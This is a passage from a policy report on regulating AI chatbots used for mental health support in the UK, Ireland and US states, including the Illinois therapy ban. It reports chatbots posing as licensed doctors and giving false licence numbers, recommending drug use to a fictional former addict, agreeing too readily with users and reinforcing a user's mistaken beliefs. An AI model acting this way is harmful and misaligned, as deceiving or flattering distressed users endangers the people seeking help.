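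The commission's main conclusion was that regulators should monitor AI products for as long as they are in use, instead of relying on a single assessment before release. The MHRA's press release compares the proposed "staged authorisations" to a learner driver's L-plates. A new product would first be used under close supervision and would gain fuller permission as evidence of its safety accumulated. The commission also wanted the public to be able to look up safety information about particular devices, and the MHRA to have stronger enforcement powers.

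On the points that matter most for chatbots, HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports the commission's finding that many makers of AI products declare them to be Class I, which leaves regulators with a limited understanding of their risks and benefits. The commission said some of these products may need more than self-registration before people use them. It also called for fines for makers who break the rules, and for an updated definition of a medical device to make clearer when the rules apply to software.

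According to HTN, 73% of respondents to the commission's research disagreed that the current framework is enough to ensure safety and performance. As with the BPS survey, worried people may have been more likely to respond.

Neither HTN's summary nor the MHRA's press release mentions general-purpose or mental health chatbots. Both are mainly about AI that the NHS or another provider uses in patients' care. Patients told the commission that they want to know when AI is used in their care, and want it to support clinicians rather than replace them. Meeting these wishes would not help someone who uses ChatGPT at home, since that person already knows it is AI and may have no clinician for it to support.

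The commission came closer to this problem when it asked, in the MHRA's call for evidence, *Regulation of AI in Healthcare information and questions*, how to monitor whether people use AI health products for their intended purpose. The question makes sense for the wellbeing companion that GPs recommend for depression. It is harder to apply to a general-purpose chatbot, which has no medical purpose for users to depart from.

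Several of the government's commitments have dates. Robinson (2026), in *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation*, reports that the MHRA will publish draft guidance by December 2026 on how makers should manage changes to AI devices, and that a full plan for all 44 recommendations will follow by spring 2027. The MHRA will begin consulting in 2027 on which AI products count as devices and which class they belong to, the subject of the commission's first recommendation, according to Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026).

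| Commitment | Status or date |
|---|---|
| Trials of how to monitor AI devices after release (AI Airlock, Phase 3) | Applications opened in October 2026 |
| Draft guidance on changes to AI devices | By December 2026 |
| Full plan for all 44 recommendations | By spring 2027 |
| Consultation on which AI products are devices, and in which class | To begin in 2027 |
| Staged authorisation | The government will "explore" it |
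| Better routes to redress for patients | The government will work on it with partners |

The dates are for guidance, plans and consultations, not new legal duties. Accepting a recommendation does not by itself change the law or give the MHRA the power to fine anyone. The second phase of the MHRA's project on mental health software began in May 2026 and will run until autumn 2028, according to the agency's *Digital mental health technology*.

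The reforms would address part of the BPS warning. If the MHRA carries them out, a company that sells a chatbot to treat depression may have to show more evidence before release and monitor more closely for harm afterwards. That would respond to practitioners' worries about inaccurate information in purpose-built products, but would not necessarily give each client clinical oversight.

The published plans do not make clear whether the device rules will cover general-purpose chatbots. The 2027 consultation gives the MHRA a chance to decide how much a chatbot's actual use should count when the company says it has no medical purpose. A new definition could bring some of these chatbots under the rules or confirm that they fall outside them.

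## Proposed remedies and the objections to them

Professional bodies and lawmakers mostly propose remedies that apply to products sold for mental health. Few of these remedies would change general-purpose chatbots that never claim to offer therapy, although most people who seek support from a chatbot use a general-purpose one.

| Remedy | Feared harm it addresses | Effect on a general-purpose chatbot that never claims to offer therapy |
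|---|---|---|
| Public information about which tools are regulated | Inaccurate information, lack of oversight | Little, beyond showing that it is not a regulated health product |
| Standards based on how people use a product | Inaccurate information, missed danger | Direct |
| Design rules for mental health tools | Over-reliance, missed danger | None unless its maker adopts them or a law imposes them |
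| Ban on AI "therapy" | All of them, by removing the product | Probably none if the ban depends on what the maker claims |
| More human services | Lack of oversight, isolation | None on the chatbot, but fewer people might rely on it |
| Practitioners asking clients about AI | Over-reliance, bad advice | None on the chatbot, but clients might use it more safely |

### Clearer labels and rules

In February 2026, BACP responded to the MHRA's consultation on AI in healthcare by asking for public information about which AI tools are regulated and how they reach decisions. It also asked for training for professionals, monitoring of harm after a product's release, and a clear division of liability between developers, healthcare organisations and clinicians.

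These changes would help most when someone chooses a tool on a client's behalf. A GP comparing two apps for depression could see which one is a registered device. If the chosen app missed a suicidal message, the family would have a better idea of who was responsible. But a teenager who already has ChatGPT on her phone is unlikely to check a list before using it, and no clinician shares responsibility for what the chatbot tells her.

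Labels can also appear inside the product. Utah requires therapy chatbots to state clearly that they are not human and to protect users' health information, according to the Associated Press report *People are talking to this AI startup's cartoon panda* (Shastri, 2025). *Illinois Bans AI Therapy. Questions about Enforcement Remain* (Rinehart, 2025) presents Utah's law as an alternative to a ban because it informs users and lets developers keep working. Disclosure can correct the belief that a chatbot is human, but people who open ChatGPT generally already know it is a program.

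The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) proposes evidence-based standards for every category of digital tool that people use for mental health, "regardless of intent". These standards would apply directly to ChatGPT. The advisory also proposes independent testing, before release, of AI systems that children can access.

The wording of such a standard could affect how chatbots respond to users in crisis. Gilbert's July 2026 paper for the Centre for Mental Health, *Unequal Benefits, Unequal Harms*, describes guidance from Australia's medical products regulator. If a general-purpose language model turns out to give health advice, its developer must either add controls to prevent this or withdraw the model and seek approval. The cheapest way to comply may be to make the chatbot refuse to discuss health, which could leave a suicidal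 user feeling abandoned. A standard that scored replies to simulated crises would instead reward developers for good answers.

Gilbert also proposes creating dedicated channels for reporting harm, agreeing on definitions of AI-related harm and actively collecting patients' own accounts. A public body could accept reports about ChatGPT even if it is not a medical device. These reports could reveal patterns that no single practitioner would notice, though they would not show how common harm is.

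### Design rules for mental health tools

*First blueprint to make AI mental health tools safe for users* (Moss, 2025) sets out six principles that the NCPS published in October 2025. Use should be time-bound, and the tool should support people without directing them, work alongside therapy, make its limits clear, respect users' autonomy and have a clear route to human help.

A time limit could reduce over-reliance, but Moss cites an estimate that only 3% of people still use a mental health app after 30 days, so most users would stop before reaching a limit of a month or more. A limit would matter more for ChatGPT, which people also keep using for work and other purposes, but OpenAI would first have to decide which conversations count as mental health support. There is no good evidence yet that limits help, because the link between heavy use and loneliness is only a correlation.

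Some of the principles could conflict with good care. A rule against directing people might stop a chatbot from telling somebody to give up their medication, but it could also encourage the chatbot to agree too easily with users, which worries practitioners. A rule that chatbots should work only alongside therapy would, if taken literally, exclude everyone who has no therapist. Moss herself cites NHS data suggesting that 16,522 people had waited more than 18 months for mental health treatment.

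The American Psychological Association also recommends that developers prompt users to take breaks, make chatbots seem less human and limit what they remember, so that users do not feel they are in a continuing relationship. Limiting memory conflicts with OpenAI's safety summaries, which depend on notes from earlier conversations. A developer could keep only those notes, but they would include some of the most sensitive things a user has said.

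The NCPS principles are voluntary. The society has shared them with NHS Talking Therapies, and an NHS service could choose to buy only tools that meet them. That would influence purpose-built products, but OpenAI does not need an NHS contract to reach people in distress. The NCPS also wants dedicated regulation based on the principles. This would affect general-purpose chatbots only if the law covered how people use a product as well as how its maker describes it.

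### The Irish call for a ban

On 26 March 2026, the College of Psychiatrists of Ireland, the Irish Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy (IACP) and the Psychological Society of Ireland called for a ban on AI "therapy". In IACP's *Healthcare bodies demand immediate ban on AI 'therapy'* (2026), they argue that an AI "therapist" has neither the duty nor the ability to alert others to danger, that it may confirm delusions, and that it can deepen dependence on artificial company. They add that users are not trained to recognise good therapy and so may not notice when it goes wrong. This last point also applies to clients of a poor human therapist, although they may be able to complain to a professional body.

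The press release contains two different demands. Representatives of the IACP and the Psychological Society want a ban on all AI therapy. Lorcan Martin, president of the College of Psychiatrists, asks Ireland to prohibit "unregulated" AI therapy and to set clinical standards for any AI tool used in a psychological context. Under Martin's proposal, a well-tested product could stay on the market. The standards might also cover ChatGPT when people use it for support, which a ban limited to products marketed as therapy would not.

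The bodies say they represent 14,300 professionals. This figure is the sum of their memberships, so it double-counts anyone who belongs to two of them. It also does not measure how many members favour a ban.

### The Illinois law

Illinois already has a law of this kind, the *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which took effect in August 2025. Nobody may provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public in the state unless a licensed professional conducts it. The Act defines therapy as services provided to "diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental or behavioural health. It exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help material that does not claim to be therapy. The state regulator can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation.

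Licensed therapists may still use AI for tasks such as scheduling, billing and notes. They need the client's written consent if AI works from a recording or transcript of a session. They may not let AI make therapeutic decisions on its own, counsel clients directly or detect emotions.

It is unclear whether the Act covers ChatGPT. Read broadly, it could, because a chatbot that comforts a depressed user is improving that person's mental health. But OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT as therapy, and a court might treat its answers as self-help material. In IGPA's *Q&A with Sara Gerke on Illinois being first state to ban AI*, Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, says the Act stops companies from marketing AI as a therapist but patients can still turn to ChatGPT. On that reading, a therapist in Chicago would break the law by letting ChatGPT counsel a client between sessions, but no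 one would break it if the client had the same conversation at home.

The known effects of the Illinois law are mostly changes that companies made. Ash, an AI therapy app, blocked users in the state. Another app, Earkick, stayed, though its chief executive said that much about the law was still "very muddy". Shastri reports that Earkick had described its cartoon panda on its website as an "empathetic AI counselor", but by the end of September 2025 was calling it a "chatbot for self care". Shastri mentions no change in how the panda talks to users, so the new label may not have made anyone safer.

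Gerke sees the departure of some apps as a sign that the law is having an effect, but doubts that $10,000 is enough to deter companies. The Act does not define what counts as one violation, so the total penalty is uncertain. The maker of an app with 1,000 users in Illinois could owe $10 million if each user counted separately, but at most $10,000 if the whole product counted once.

No published study appears to show whether Illinois's law has left people there better or worse off. Researchers could compare crisis-line calls and requests for therapy in states with and without bans, before and after each ban began. They now have more states to compare, because *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont as well as Illinois. California has considered a similar restriction, in a bill whose author wanted AI to be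 able to support clinicians but not practise psychotherapy (Ibarra, 2026, *As AI 'Therapists' Dish Out Advice*).

States can also limit their action to false credentials. Pennsylvania sued Character.AI in May 2026 over chatbots that posed as licensed doctors. The following month, White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*, reported that chatbots on five other sites had given journalists false Pennsylvania medical licence numbers when prompted. The lawsuit had evidently not changed the whole market, although a month is a short time. This approach also would not affect chatbots that give bad advice without claiming a licence.

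### Waiting lists and less careful products

Nicholas Jacobson, the senior researcher on the Therabot trial, objects that strict bans defend a system that is "really failing folks". According to Shastri, he also complains that Illinois gives developers no clear way to show that an app is safe and effective. Jacobson has a financial interest in Therabot, but he is right that the Act contains no such procedure.

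Kyle Hillman, who lobbied for the Illinois and Nevada bills on behalf of social workers, replied that not everybody who feels sad needs a therapist. For people with serious problems or suicidal thoughts, Hillman said, offering a bot because of a staff shortage is "such a privileged position". This is convincing for people in danger, since no good trial supports leaving them alone with a chatbot, but less so for people with mild depression who face a long wait, because several trials found that chatbots helped more than waiting did.

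A broader ban would leave more people without any help. Illinois residents who lost access to Ash could still use ChatGPT. A ban that also covered ChatGPT would prevent that switch to a less careful product, but it would make the waiting-list problem worse.

Gilbert writes that purpose-built tools may be safer and easier to audit than general-purpose chatbots, yet they face stricter rules and have far fewer users. Woebot withdrew its consumer chatbot in 2025, and Gilbert cites reports that the cost of compliance and rapid advances in generative AI had made its business hard to sustain. Tightening the rules only for purpose-built products could drive out more of them.

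However, general-purpose chatbots are not always less safe than those built for mental health. In a small trial, ChatGPT did not do significantly worse than the purpose-built ChatMind, and recent general-purpose models handle many simulated crises well. The danger of switching depends on which product people leave, which they switch to and how ill they are.

Szoke, Pridgen and Held (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health Services Under Illinois Public Act 104‐0054*, suggest how a tool could qualify for an exception. It would normally need at least two randomised trials showing that it matches or beats an established treatment without causing harm. Its developers would also have to state which patients they had tested it on and show that it worked as intended in at least 80% of sampled conversations.

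The first requirement is demanding enough to exclude Therabot's trial, which used a waiting list as its comparison group. But an 80% pass mark is too low for emergencies, because a tool could pass even if it responded badly to one suicidal user in five. Developers might also have to repeat tests whenever they changed the underlying model.

Szoke and colleagues warn that the Illinois law has no explicit exemption for research, so it could prevent the trials that would show whether a tool deserves an exception. The law may also prohibit software that listens to therapy sessions and alerts the therapist to signs of suicide risk, because doing so could count as detecting a mental state. Such software might make clients safer while leaving a practitioner in charge.

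### The professions' own interest

Therapists stand to gain if governments keep chatbots out of therapy. Marketplace's *New Illinois law restricts the use of AI in psychotherapy* (2025) reports that a group of social workers asked the Illinois legislator Bob Morgan to look into therapy bots. The state regulator's press release, *Gov. Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (IDFPR, 2025), says the law will protect patients and the jobs of the state's behavioural health providers. It credits the state branch of the National Association of Social Workers with helping to produce the law. Rinehart counts the law among those that mix legitimate safety concerns with economic protectionism.

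A claim can be true even if the person making it has a stake in the outcome. If therapists say that chatbots miss signs of suicidal thinking, researchers can test the chatbots, and the results do not depend on who made the claim. Self-interest matters more when nobody can check a claim, as with the BPS's unexplained figure of 76% for harm to client wellbeing. Self-interest is also a reason to look closely at the examples people cite. The Illinois press release, for instance, cites a chatbot that recommended "a small hit of meth" to a fictional former addict.

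People outside the profession have raised similar concerns. The Consumer Federation of America led a coalition of consumer, digital rights, labour and disability groups that asked regulators to investigate AI companies over chatbots posing as therapists. Jared Moore, who led the Stanford study of chatbots as therapists, told the Daily Herald that the deceptive marketing of such tools is "very obvious". Chatbot companies have the opposite interest to therapists. When Ash blocked people in Illinois, it showed them a message urging them to email their legislators.

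Self-interest is a bigger problem when a profession chooses the remedy than when it describes the harm. A ban on false licence claims protects clients from deception without restricting honest competitors. Illinois passed a ban with no exception for products that work, which also protects therapists from competition that might benefit clients. Other professional proposals are less restrictive. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told Shastri that chatbots built on science, with expert input and human monitoring, could help people before they reach a crisis.

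### Therapists who use ChatGPT

Many therapists use general-purpose chatbots in their work. ICT&Health's *Half of psychotherapists use chatbots not built for therapy* (2026) describes a survey of 766 mental health professionals in 30 countries. Of these, 54.6% used generative AI in their psychotherapy practice, and nearly 85% of those users used ChatGPT. Only 18.3% of respondents had received any formal training in generative AI. Among users, 41.9% used AI to plan treatment, slightly more than used it for administration. Keen users may have been more likely to respond, so the true level of use could be lower.

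Charlotte Blease, one of the researchers, argues that public debate has focused on patients who use chatbots and ignored clinicians who use them without training or oversight. This looks like a double standard, but the practitioners' warning could still be right. A therapist who asks ChatGPT for a treatment plan can reject a bad one and remains responsible for the client's care. This protection is weaker if the therapist does not know how such tools fail.

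Blease worries most about privacy, because clinicians are probably pasting clients' details into tools that weren't designed to keep clinical information confidential. People who use ChatGPT themselves can choose what to reveal, but clients may not know that their therapist has pasted in session notes. Training of the kind BACP recommends and clear rules on consent would address this problem, but neither would affect how clients use general-purpose chatbots at home.

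### More human services

More therapists would reduce the number of people who use ChatGPT or a purpose-built chatbot because they have no alternative, though the chatbots themselves would not change. In 2025 the BPS asked for investment in staff, and the American Psychological Association warns policymakers not to use the promise of AI as an excuse to cut the human workforce.

This remedy is slow, because new therapists take years to train. It also would not reach everyone. Some people in Mind's poll preferred AI to formal support, and people like them might still choose a chatbot even if waiting lists disappeared.

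Gilbert is concerned about people who are poor, isolated or waiting for treatment, and extra services would matter most to them. They may depend most on a chatbot and have nobody nearby to notice when something goes wrong. Gilbert expects a two-tier system in which wealthier users pay for products with access to a human therapist and others get only automated help. In an American poll he cites, 30% of uninsured adults had used AI for mental health advice, compared with 14% of insured adults. The gap may be smaller in Britain because NHS care is free, but people who can afford private therapy can still avoid a long wait.

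There is more evidence of unequal use than of unequal harm. Gilbert acknowledges that nobody knows how much harm the most vulnerable users suffer, and that data on deprivation, ethnicity and severe mental illness are particularly poor. The benefits may be unequal too, since older people and those without good internet access may gain little from chatbots. A ban would also affect people unequally, because those with money could replace a chatbot with a private therapist.

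AI can sometimes bring people into human care. Gilbert cites a preliminary study in which a self-referral chatbot in NHS services helped increase referrals among Asian and Black people. He also wants people with experience of mental health problems to share decisions about the design and regulation of AI tools. They may notice unhealthy dependence or a dismissive tone that engineers would miss.

### Asking clients about AI

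Practitioners can ask clients about AI without waiting for a company or a parliament to act. The American Psychological Association's advisory tells clinicians to raise the subject themselves, and Shaddy Saba and William Weeks recommend the same in a JAMA Psychiatry paper. In Michigan Public's *'How are you using AI?'* (2026), Saba suggests opening by mentioning that many people now use tools like ChatGPT for emotional support and asking whether the client has tried it, then asking what the client found helpful and what caused problems.

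The answers can be useful even if the chatbot has done no harm. Wright gives the example of a client who takes marital problems to a chatbot to avoid a difficult conversation with their spouse. A therapist who knows this can help the client prepare for that conversation. Tom Insel, a former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, points out that people often tell chatbots things they would be afraid to tell another person, which may include suicidal thoughts.

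The Anxiety and Depression Association of America (ADAA) says that practitioners should understand how a chatbot's tendencies interact with a particular condition, beyond knowing that chatbots make mistakes. For example, someone with OCD may use a chatbot to seek reassurance, and someone with an eating disorder may ask whether a harmful habit is acceptable and get an encouraging reply.

The client and practitioner can then agree how to use the chatbot. The American Psychological Association advises people to ask chatbots to challenge their thinking, to check mental health information with a practitioner and to stop chatbot use from interfering with sleep or time with others. These habits also work with general-purpose chatbots. But the approach doesn't reach people who never see a practitioner, and no trial appears to have tested whether it improves clients' health. A disapproving question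 could also make clients hide their use.

Gilbert's experience shows what a practitioner can add. ChatGPT gave him useful information about withdrawal from an anti-anxiety medicine, but later reinforced his belief that eye movements caused his anxiety. When he sent his therapist an account of the replies, the therapist told him to stop using it, saying it encouraged his tendency to look inwards too much. Gilbert later returned to ChatGPT, mainly for feedback on his day. He no longer has a therapist, and he says he uses the chatbot more when he has a setback.
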